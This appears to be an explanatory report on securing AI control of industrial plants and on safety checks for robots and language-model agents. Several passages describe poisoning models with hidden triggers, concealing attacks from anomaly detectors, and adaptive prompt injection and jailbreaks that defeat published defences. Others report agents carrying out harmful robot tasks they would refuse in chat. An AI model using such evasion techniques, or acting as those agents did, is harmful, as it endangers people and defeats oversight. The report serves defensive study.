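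These results do not measure how likely an AI is to burst a real vessel. The agents began with access that many plants would deny them, and the PLCs were deliberately easy to alter. No operator could intervene, and none of the processes had a separate safety system. Thirty seconds is also short for equipment that takes minutes to overheat. But stronger models have appeared since, and an unfamiliar protocol will probably delay them less. Zhou and colleagues conclude that obscurity slows an attacker but should not count as a lasting defence.

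### Zones and one-way links

IEC 62443, the main family of security standards for industrial control, divides a plant's network into zones of devices with similar security needs. Devices in different zones may communicate only through controlled links called conduits. The reactor could have one zone for office computers, another for the AI and the ordinary PLCs, and a third for the safety system. The standard calls for safety equipment to have its own zone. If that is impossible, the owner must treat the whole shared zone as safety-related.

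Zones limit how far an intruder can get. Someone who takes over an office computer should not be able to reach a valve, and someone who takes over the AI should not be able to reach the trip. Zones fail if a forgotten connection bypasses the conduit. CISA warns that even well-run water companies may have cellular modems that a contractor installed and nobody recorded.

The standard also gives each zone a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources. The levels describe the kind of attacker. Unlike the similar-looking safety integrity levels, they contain no failure rate, so an owner cannot use them as factors in the layer calculation.

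A one-way gateway, or data diode, is the strictest kind of conduit. In a typical design, a light source on one side sends data along an optical fibre to a detector on the other. The receiving side has no light source, so no software can send data back. The agencies behind the August advisory recommend such gateways, where appropriate, for sending plant records to other networks.

A data diode, which passes data in only one direction, suits an AI that only gives advice. The AI receives plant data through the diode, and an operator reads its recommendations on a separate screen. An AI that moves valves has to send commands, so it must sit inside the control zone, but a diode can still enforce the one-way link from the safety system to the AI. A diode doesn't stop attacks carried in on a USB drive or a technician's laptop. It also can't stop poisoned records from reaching the model's provider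 and being used to train a faulty model, which someone installs by hand months later.

### Signed models and updates

A digital signature lets a device check where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it. The provider uses a secret key to calculate the signature from the file, and the reactor's computer verifies the signature with a matching public key. If someone changes even one number in the model file, the check fails and the computer should refuse to load it.

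Checking the provider's signature stops substitution and tampering on the way to the plant, but it does not show that what the provider signed is safe. Stuxnet's makers signed some of its components with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies, so the signatures were valid. In 2019 attackers broke into the system that SolarWinds, an American software company, used to build its products. The following year SolarWinds signed software that the attackers had altered and sent it to as many as 18,000 customers.

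Signatures also don't help when the training data are poisoned, because the poisoned model is the genuine one. A small amount of bad data may be enough to do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a hidden trigger that made language models produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion parameters, although the larger models had learned from far more text. A reactor model learns from sensor records, so the number may not apply to it. But the result is a reason not to assume that a large amount of good data will cancel the effect of a little bad data.

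Ordinary tests can easily miss a poisoned model that misbehaves only after a rare trigger. The owner can restrict who edits plant records, keep a separate copy of the safety system's measurements, and compare each new model with the old one in simulated emergencies. These measures may not reveal a trigger, so the limits and the trip have to prevent physical harm even if the model has one.

### False readings

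Sensors can also authenticate their messages. A thermometer, for example, attaches a code to every message, calculated with a secret key, so the receiver can detect invented or altered readings. A counter or time stamp in each message lets the receiver detect replayed readings, like those Stuxnet used. Authentication cannot detect a thermometer that someone has recalibrated, because the device then sends a wrong reading with a valid code.

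Checking sensors against one another can catch some of these cases. The heat balance described earlier compares the heat the feed should release with the heat the cooling water carries away, so an attacker has to falsify several readings consistently. But designers usually set the alarm threshold to detect accidents. If measurements can be wrong by 10 percent, accidental errors may cancel out over a day, and a running total will then show a slow build-up. An attacker, however, can keep every error in the same direction and just below the threshold. To guard against this, the plant needs at least one measurement in the balance that the attacker cannot reach.

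Small errors are also far more harmful when someone chooses them. Suppose the AI estimates the amount of unreacted material from 100 readings, and gives reading i a weight wᵢ. If the attacker can shift each reading by at most ε, the largest error in the estimate is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀₀|)

Suppose an estimate is a weighted sum of 100 temperature readings, where every weight is 1 kilogram per degree and each reading can shift by ε = 0.1 °C. Random shifts mostly cancel, so the typical error is about 1 kilogram, but an attacker who shifts every reading in the direction that lowers the estimate causes an error of 10 kilograms. A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum but has the same weakness, so a test with random noise is a poor measure of its resistance to attack.

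*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba et al., 2020) tested detectors that learn how a plant's readings normally relate to one another and raise an alarm when those relationships change. On data from a water distribution test plant, one detector caught 68 percent of the periods under attack. After the attackers adjusted just 4 of the 82 sensor signals to hide the attack, it caught 12 percent. Unless the attackers controlled at least 95 percent of the signals, replaying old readings increased the number of alarms, because the old values no longer matched the plant's other readings.

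Detectors are worth having against careless attackers, but an owner should not count one as a protection layer against an attacker who knows how it works. The trip's separately wired thermometer offers better protection because an attacker would need a different route into the plant to falsify its readings.

### Malicious instructions

If the reactor AI includes a language model, it may read shift logs, maintenance notes or suppliers' documents. Anyone who can add text to these can try to give the AI instructions. The model receives its owner's instructions and the documents as one stream of text, and nothing in its design reliably makes it follow only the owner's instructions.

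Developers have tried to protect AI models with filters that look for suspicious text, special training, and warnings in the model's instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. The original rates were lower because the developers had tested against a fixed list of known attacks, which is how a plant's own staff would probably test a defence.

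Restricting what untrusted text can affect works better. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a program. The other reads the untrusted documents but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks uses that break a set of rules. On a set of office tasks, CaMeL completed 77 percent with provable security, while the same kind of agent without the defence completed 84 percent. At a reactor, the added security would easily justify a drop of seven percentage points.

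The guarantee covers what the AI does with a document, but not whether the document is true. A false note that the new catalyst is weak could still lead the AI to suggest more feed, even if the note contains no instructions. The plant should therefore check numbers taken from text against measurements, and a model that reads outside documents should not be allowed to control the valves.

### Physical keys

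Many PLCs and safety controllers have a key switch that must be in a particular position before anyone can load a new program. Keeping the key out of that position stops a remote attacker from loading one. After the Triton attack, Schneider Electric, which makes the Triconex controllers, told customers never to leave the key in "program" when they were not configuring the controller, and to remove and secure it, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*.

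Turning the key to "run" can also lock in an attacker's changes, because the switch preserves whatever the controller already contains. The agencies that described the Iranian-linked campaign recommend the "run" position, but advise owners to check the program first.

Once Triton's code was in a controller, it accepted the attackers' commands in any key position. A switch that physically disconnects the programming line is therefore stronger than one whose position the controller's software reads, because altered software can ignore the switch's position. Many attacks also do not need a new program. The agents in PLCBench changed only the values that the existing programs used, so a key that blocks only reprogramming would not have stopped them.

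### Protections without software

Nobody can use a network to reprogram a relief valve, a bursting disc (a thin metal plate that gives way at a set pressure), a fuse that melts and cuts off the heater, or a heater too small to do harm. To disable one of these, an attacker has to visit the plant or persuade someone there to do it. These protections therefore don't share the route that made the alarm and the trip fail together.

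Designers often size such devices for plausible accidents, so the devices may be too small for an attack. For the reactor, they should assume that an attacker controls the feed, the heater, the cooling and the trip at the same time, and has had as long as needed to prepare. If 200 kilograms of material can accumulate, the relief valve has to cope with all of it. The 20-kilogram feed tank makes this much easier, but the operator should check that the last load has reacted before each refill. She should use a local gauge or a sample, because an attacker could falsify the figure on her screen.

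Simple devices also have drawbacks. A relief valve can corrode or clog, so it needs inspection. It may release material that the plant then has to contain, and its setting cannot change with the recipe. An owner would not want to rely on such devices alone. They are most valuable as the last layer of protection, in case an attack has disabled all the others.

### When security and safety conflict

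Security staff want to install updates quickly, while safety engineers want to leave a tested system alone. If the plant shuts down for maintenance once a year, a weakness that becomes public the day after it restarts could stay unpatched for twelve months. But a faulty update to the safety system could disable the trip, and repeating the system's 300 tests would take 25 hours. The agencies advise installing updates during planned downtime, with possible exceptions for weaknesses that attackers are known to exploit. They also advise testing each update away from the live process first.

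Separating the AI from the safety system makes this conflict easier to manage. If the safety case already assumes that the AI can give any command, the plant can update the AI's computer within days, because the trip also protects against a faulty update there. The safety system's update can wait for the next shutdown if the system is on its own network with the key removed. If both run on one computer, the owner has to choose between leaving a known weakness unpatched and relying on a trip that nobody has retested.

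Locking an account after five wrong passwords slows down guessing, but it also lets an attacker lock out an operator by entering wrong passwords on purpose. During a runaway, she could lose the two minutes she has to respond. An emergency stop should therefore need no login. A wired button can shut the feed and open the cooling, while reopening the feed or changing a limit still requires full identification. The plant also needs a clean offline copy of each PLC's program, because the attackers in July 2026 changed the passwords.

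Fail-safe design can also help an attacker. If the reactor trips whenever a sensor message fails authentication, anyone who can disturb the network can stop production. Tripping is still the right choice for the reactor, because a lost batch is much better than a burst vessel. It would be the wrong choice for a hospital's heating or an aircraft, where shutting down is itself dangerous. Even at the reactor, an attacker could cause false trips until frustrated staff leave the bypass on.

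### Should the AI be on the control network at all?

The simplest defence is to keep the AI off the control network and have it only advise people. An attacker who stole an account or planted an instruction could then reach a valve only through an operator. Removing PLCs from the internet would have prevented many of the 2026 attacks, and every successful agent in PLCBench began with a network connection to its target.

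Operators have practical reasons for connecting equipment. At Yokkaichi, direct control saved a great deal of steam and spared the operators constant valve adjustments. Small utilities may depend on contractors who monitor and repair equipment remotely, and the US agencies acknowledge that some of these contractors rely on internet access. A disconnected model can also become outdated without its provider noticing. Stuxnet showed that disconnecting equipment doesn't guarantee safety.

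Much of the disagreement goes away once the AI's connection to the equipment is considered separately from its connection to the internet. An AI can control valves from a computer inside the plant that has no internet access. The plant can send data out through a one-way gateway and have a technician test new models and install them by hand. The plant would keep most of the savings, but updates would be slower and the provider could not fix faults remotely. If contractors need remote access, they can use a monitored gateway that staff open for each job and that gives no access to the safety system.

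Whether the AI should command the valves depends on the worst harm it could do with them. For the reactor, there is a good case for connecting it if the feed tank, the relief valve and a separate trip can keep the vessel safe under any combination of commands. An attacker who took over the AI could then ruin batches but would need another way in to hurt anyone. If those protections are missing, or share a workstation with the AI, the owner should keep the AI as an adviser until that changes, because saving steam does not justify the risk that someone with one stolen password could burst the vessel.

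## Do these methods work for robots and language-model agents?

The reactor AI has one job, and its engineers know that the main danger is a runaway reaction, which they can detect with a thermometer and stop at 95 °C. A household robot may have to clear a table, water a plant and fetch medicine on the same morning, in a home its designers have never seen, so nobody can list every dangerous state it might reach.

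Some of these hazards depend on what the objects are, not on how the robot moves. Carrying a cup of cold water over a child's head is harmless, but the same movement with boiling water could scald the child. *EMBGuard* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plant with a power strip beneath it. Watering the plant is dangerous, but moving the power strip away is not, so a checker has to consider the action and the scene together.

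Two kinds of general-purpose model control such robots. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools in several steps to reach a goal. On a robot, the tools may be commands such as "pick up the object at this point". In a chemical plant, they might change the setpoints. Some robots use both kinds of model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that plans a task and calls on a VLA to carry out each step.

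Even when hazards are listed carefully, it is hard to test a robot against all of them. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, collected 57 kinds of household hazard from safety standards and insurance surveys. They then merged duplicates and dropped hazards that a robot arm could not cause or that the simulator could not represent, such as gas leaks, which left 17 for their simulated tests.

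### Three views of where safety belongs

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* that robots need safeguards outside the model as well as safety training, because the usual training concerns text, while the harm a robot can do depends on its surroundings. Like them, Or wants an independent check between the model and the hardware.

Other researchers want the model itself to recognise danger. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* that routine precautions such as smoke alarms leave a "long tail" of rare accidents, and they consider it essential that models understand human safety in these cases too. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assembled 40,000 examples for this kind of training in *EmbodiSafety*.

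A third group would let the model propose actions but never execute them. Vyas and colleagues treat the model as a planner and require every proposal to pass an external check. Zheng and colleagues similarly regard large models as assistants.

These views overlap in practice. Google DeepMind trains its models for safety, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* also compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. The main disagreement is about which safeguard should still work when the others have failed.

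### Checking the plan from outside

RoboGuard, the system that Ravichandran and colleagues built, sits between a robot and the language model that plans its actions. The designer first gives it general rules. In the experiments these were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid hazardous areas. RoboGuard then works in three steps:

1. The robot's mapping software records the places and objects it has found and how they connect.
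2. A second language model reads the rules and the map and writes specific restrictions, such as "never go to region 3" when someone is standing there. It never sees the user's request, so a malicious user cannot argue with it.
3. An ordinary program translates the proposed plan into formal logic and compares it with the restrictions. If the plan breaks one, the program substitutes a plan that obeys them all.

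Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the third step always produces a plan that satisfies the restrictions. A language model wrote those restrictions, and the proof does not cover whether they are the right ones.

The tests of RoboGuard covered seven harmful behaviours, including colliding with a person, knocking a shelf onto someone and blocking an emergency exit. Each method of attack had 210 trials, using ten phrasings of each request in three kinds of simulated surroundings. Without RoboGuard, the robot's planner complied with only 1.3 percent of direct requests, but with 92.3 percent when an attack program rewrote them to get around the planner's training. RoboGuard cut the latter figure to 2.3 percent, or 5.2 percent when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state. The robot could still do all the harmless tasks.

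In tests on a real wheeled robot, the attack program succeeded on all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and on none when RoboGuard was active. With only 35 attempts, the attack's true success rate against RoboGuard could still be as high as about 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The experiments counted a plan as unsafe if it carried out one of the seven abuses. They did not test accidents that follow from an innocent request, which the system could also be used to prevent, or how fast or forcefully the robot moved. Ravichandran and colleagues say that their form of logic may be unsuitable when safety depends on such dynamics. The system can also fail if the mapping software overlooks a person, because the second model then lacks the information it needs to write a restriction that protects them.

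The quality of the restrictions also depended on whether the second model reasoned step by step before writing them. In one set of simulated offices, 4.3 percent of attacks succeeded when it did, and 12.8 percent when it had to write them immediately. Some failures involved missing subtle meanings, such as that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

### Teaching the model to recognise danger

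Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark measures whether models understand physical danger. The 2025 version, ASIMOV-2.0, has 319 written scenarios based on US hospital injury reports and 287 short, computer-generated videos of situations that become unsafe. It also has 164 images, each with a limit on the robot, such as the most weight it can lift. Pointing to an object that would break the limit counts as a violation.

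On average, the leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in 92.3 percent of the written scenarios. They did worse at judging actions and images. The best model correctly judged how an action would affect the risk in 74 percent of cases, and every model violated the robot's limits in at least 38.6 percent of the image tests. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

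Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on just 200 images paired with limits. The examples showed the model how to list the objects and check each against the limit before answering, and further training penalised violations. It had the lowest violation rate of the models they compared. This supports the view that training can work, but the same process generated the training and test images, so a real kitchen would be a harder test.

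ASIMOV-2.0 grades only answers and does not test robot motion. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026, and this version is closer to testing a robot in operation. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether an agent directing a robot refuses tasks that break operating limits and triggers a protective stop after a hardware fault or when a person is too close. It also tests whether the agent avoids giving the VLA tasks that it probably cannot do, and asks people for help when an instruction or scene is unclear.

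*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, calls this benchmark necessary but insufficient, because it does not address what a specific robot may do at a specific site. A robot with an excellent score might reasonably be allowed to carry hot pans in a restaurant kitchen but not in a nursery.

### Models that refuse in words but not in action

In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety training for conversation still works when a model controls a robot. They gave seven models five dangerous tasks, first as text and then through a simulated two-armed robot. The tasks were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, put a screwdriver in a toaster, put a lithium power bank in water, pour ammonia and bleach into one cup, and stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll.

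The models refused 73 percent of the text requests but only 19 percent of the tasks when they saw camera images and directed the simulated grippers. Telling them what the objects were did not help. Six of the models then controlled a physical robot. They refused 18 percent of the 612 trials in which they directed the grippers, and three of them refused 41 percent of the 252 trials in which they directed the arm joints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every text request, refused none of its trials on the physical robot.

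Identifying an object did not always lead to caution. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the ammonia and bleach in 21 of the 22 trials in which it directed the grippers, but still tried to pour them in 18 of those 21. Only 12 of 214 safety refusals on the physical robot came after the task had begun, so a model may not stop if a child walks in halfway through.

Sun and colleagues recorded whether a model refused for safety reasons, but not whether an injury would have followed. All five tasks were dangerous and each had only one wording, so the experiment could not measure needless refusals.

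Chang and colleagues also measured what happened after the decision. They built 91 hazardous scenes and 12 safe ones in a simulator. In 27 of the hazardous scenes, the harm was clear from the original instruction alone, as in a request to place a knife on a baby. In the other 64, the harm depended at least partly on what the image showed, as in a request to close a microwave when a cat is in the way of the door. They counted an episode as harmful if the robot produced a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box resting on a lit burner. The simulator did not model fire, heat or breakage, so they used these arrangements as a substitute for actual injury or damage.

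Across 12 language-model agents, 37 percent of the hazardous episodes ended in harm, 27 percent in a safe refusal and 35 percent in failure for other reasons. Harm rose to 50 percent when only the image revealed the danger. In about half of the harmful episodes, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Tasks that could lead to poisoning ended in harm 61 percent of the time. One such task was placing a closed medicine bottle beside a baby, which does not look violent.

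A low harm rate could also be misleading. One agent, Qwen3-VL-235B, caused harm in only 3 percent of episodes but failed at the task in 94 percent. The VLAs almost never refused, and they caused more harm after Chang and colleagues trained them to do the tasks better. For one of them, π0.5, harm rose from 19 to 35 percent. A robot can therefore become more dangerous as it becomes more useful, even if its judgement has not changed.

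These experiments are strong evidence against relying on safety training designed for conversation, but weaker evidence against training aimed at physical action, because most of these models may have had little of it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused safely in 72 percent of the hazardous episodes, and reminding all the agents that the people and animals in the images were living beings cut harm from 37 to 30 percent. Training and instructions help, but even the two most cautious agents caused harm in about a quarter of the hazardous episodes.

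### From a fault to an approved action

Process plants are a better setting for a model that only proposes, because their equipment is known and engineers can often simulate it. The 2026 tutorial by Vyas and colleagues describes how a language-model agent could help a plant recover from a fault without shutting down. One of its examples is a stirred reactor whose cooling surface slowly becomes fouled. The process would run as follows:

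1. Fault-detection software notices that the cooling valve has to open further and further to hold the same temperature, and reports fouling.
2. The agent retrieves relevant facts from a knowledge graph, a database of the plant's equipment, connections, limits and interlocks.
3. The language model receives the readings, the fault report and these facts. It proposes new targets for the temperature, the liquid level and the inlet flow.
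4. A separate validator tries the proposal in a simulation that starts from the plant's current state. If the model has asked for a lower temperature, the number may be within the allowed range, but the simulation will show that the cooling valve is already fully open and cannot deliver it.
5. The validator rejects the proposal and explains which limit it broke and by how much. The model tries again, perhaps with a lower inlet flow so that the reaction produces less heat.
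6. If the validator accepts, the ordinary PID loops receive the new targets. If the model uses up its allowed attempts, a fallback that engineers designed in advance takes over.

Before accepting a proposal, the validator checks how long the plant would be unsafe, how soon it would recover, whether it would stay safe, and whether the valves have enough capacity.

Choices such as which pump to use need a different validator, one that checks whether the named equipment exists and whether the proposed route is allowed. This check takes almost no time and catches invented component names, but it cannot detect whether a valve has enough capacity left.

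Vyas and colleagues write that the model "never holds execution authority", but an approved proposal takes effect without a person's consent, so the model in effect has authority over everything the validator will accept. If the simulation of the example reactor ignored unreacted material, the validator might approve a temperature low enough for feed to accumulate, and the model's proposal would then have caused the danger.

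Vyas and colleagues suggest that many attempts are practical when validation is fast, but each attempt gives a bad proposal another chance to pass. Telling the model exactly why it failed helps it find a good recovery, but may also help it find a bad one that passes. The limit on attempts should therefore depend on the validator's reliability as well as its speed.

The tutorial advises against using a language model when a table of rules already covers the faults, when the plant must react within milliseconds, or when a few fixed responses are enough. It provides two simulated plants that others can use to test such agents, but reports no performance figures. The design is sensible, but how often it would find a safe recovery in a working plant is unknown.

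The method is harder to apply to a household robot. No validator has an accurate simulation of every kitchen, and asking a person to approve each movement would defeat the purpose of having a robot.

### Between a check on meaning and a check on motion

A robot can pass a check on its instructions and another on its motion and still cause an accident. In an example from Or, a warehouse robot is told to "move to the target pallet". The instruction passes the check on meaning, and the motion controller accepts the speed because its map shows a clear path. But the map is out of date, and neither check tests whether it is reliable enough to act on.

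Or's review compares eleven areas of research and finds that none alone settles whether a robot should carry out a particular action. A complete check would also cover whether the robot can physically do it, whether the site allows it there, whether it will remain safe over the next few seconds, and what to do if any of these conditions isn't met. Many of the necessary methods exist, but they assume different things about one another. For example, a barrier function assumes someone has already defined the right safe region and measured the robot's position in it.

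For the cup of boiling water, a designer could have the first check set a limit that the second enforces. If the model classifies the water as hot, the robot must keep the cup at least a metre from any person, and a barrier function can enforce that distance. If the model misclassifies the water as cold, the barrier function has no limit to enforce. It would be safer to treat every cup as hot until a temperature sensor shows otherwise, but no such sensor exists to detect whether a bottle contains medicine or whether a shelf is within a toddler's reach.

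Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem as a gap between symbols and physical control. Software turns images into labels such as "pedestrian", uses the labels to make a decision, and turns the decision into movement. It can lose information at each step. They recommend that the vision software pass on its uncertainty and report "unknown" when it cannot identify something. The motion controller can then slow down instead of acting on a guess as if it were certain.

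Some robots try to avoid accidents by predicting the result of an action before taking it. A prediction program that has learned how the robot's surroundings behave is called a world model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a robot safe. If a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden behind a box, its world model may predict a clear path. The robot's planning program then chooses that path, and a delay in the controls may leave too little time to stop when the obstacle reappears.

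Planning can also make prediction errors worse. A planner that compares many possible actions tends to choose ones whose results the world model predicts too optimistically. A predicted video may look realistic and still get the physics wrong. Some world models learn only what helps with the task, so one trained to deliver cups quickly might not represent temperature. If the same network predicts the result and chooses the action, one mistake can affect both, so the network is a poor check on its own decisions. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish evidence about predictions from evidence about what happens when a robot acts on those predictions.

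### Is a second language model an adequate checker?

Models recognise danger more often when assessing risk is their only task, which is the best argument for using a second model. Chang and colleagues showed each agent the hazardous scenes and asked only whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. Ten of the 12 agents rated more than 87 percent of the instructions as risky, although most of them had rarely refused when controlling the robot. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna rated 96 percent as risky, but had caused harm in 63 percent of cases when it controlled the robot.

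GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 39 percent of the hazardous episodes, but when asked about the risk, it missed it in 11 percent of the instructions. If a second copy checked the first and their mistakes were independent, harm would fall to about 4 percent. The two copies would probably overlook many of the same hazards, though, and if the first copy caused harm in every case the checker missed, the figure would be 11 percent. Either result would be a large improvement, but a safety function that misses 11 percent of dangerous requests falls just short of even SIL 1, which allows at most 10 percent.

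The question in this experiment was also easier than the one a working robot faces, because the hazards were visible from the start and the model could answer before anything moved. A useful checker would have to keep checking throughout the task and respond quickly enough to stop the arm.

The checker would also have to avoid false alarms. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 actions a day, one of which is dangerous, and the checker wrongly blocks 5 percent of the safe ones. The robot would stop needlessly about 50 times a day, and its owner might well switch the checker off.

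Choi and colleagues trained small models as dedicated checkers on 15,100 pairs of images and actions. Some pairs showed a hazard that the action avoided. On 329 real scenes, open models of up to 235 billion parameters that lacked this training judged fewer than half of the actions correctly. The trained checkers, with 2 or 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as much larger commercial models from 2025 and raised far fewer false alarms. The main test used still images, so it did not measure whether a checker would stop a moving robot in time.

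A second language model is therefore a useful extra layer, particularly for hazards that no sensor can measure. It should be able to block an action but not to relax any other limit, and it should not see the user's arguments for the action. It isn't an adequate last layer, and in a safety calculation owners should give it no more credit than they would give a human operator.

### Which methods carry over?

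| Method | Use with a general-purpose robot or agent |
|---|---|
| Force, speed and energy limits | Unchanged, because they don't depend on the task |
| Wired emergency stop | Unchanged, but the designer must consider what the robot may be holding |
| Separate sensors that detect people | Unchanged for keeping a distance, but not for recognising hot or poisonous objects |
| Interlocks and trips on plant equipment | Unchanged, whichever model proposes the setpoints |
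| Simplex and barrier functions | Only for dangers that engineers can express in measurable terms |
| Long periods of failure-free testing | Only for the tasks, surroundings and model version in the test |
| A complete list of dangerous states | Not possible in open surroundings |

Force and speed limits work whatever the model intends. The energy of a moving arm is

E = ½·m·v²

so halving the speed cuts it to a quarter. An arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms has 5 joules at 1 metre a second and about 0.3 joules at 0.25 metres a second. But a large cup of boiling water holds about 80,000 joules more heat than the same water at body temperature. Slowing the arm makes a spill less likely but does almost nothing to reduce the harm if the water lands on someone.

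An emergency stop has to bypass the model. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) reports that several VLAs that would not complete a prohibited task from the beginning still finished it if they took over partway through. Others stopped the task but did something else unsafe, such as dropping a bottle. The paper proposes training the robot to hold still safely from any point in a task. This training is a useful addition to a stop button but can't replace one, because the response still comes from the model.

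The same applies to models that watch for people. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid robot when someone is nearby and restarts it when the area is clear. Google DeepMind's safety page for an earlier version described such a feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A laser scanner wired to the stop circuit measures distance without interpreting the scene, so engineers can test it in the usual way.

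Cutting the power does not always make a robot arm safe. Brakes can hold the arm still, but the designer must also decide whether the gripper opens. It may drop a hot pan if it opens, or trap someone's hand if it stays closed. A gripper weak enough for a person to pull free could stay closed during a stop, but it could carry only light objects.

For hazards that depend on meaning, limiting what the robot can reach is often more reliable than improving its judgement. The family can lock the medicine cupboard, an interlock can stop the cooker from lighting while the robot is working, and the kettle can have a maximum temperature too low to scald. None of these measures requires a model to recognise a child or a poison. But each also reduces what the robot can do, and a robot that can neither cook nor fetch medicine may not be worth buying for someone who needs help with both.
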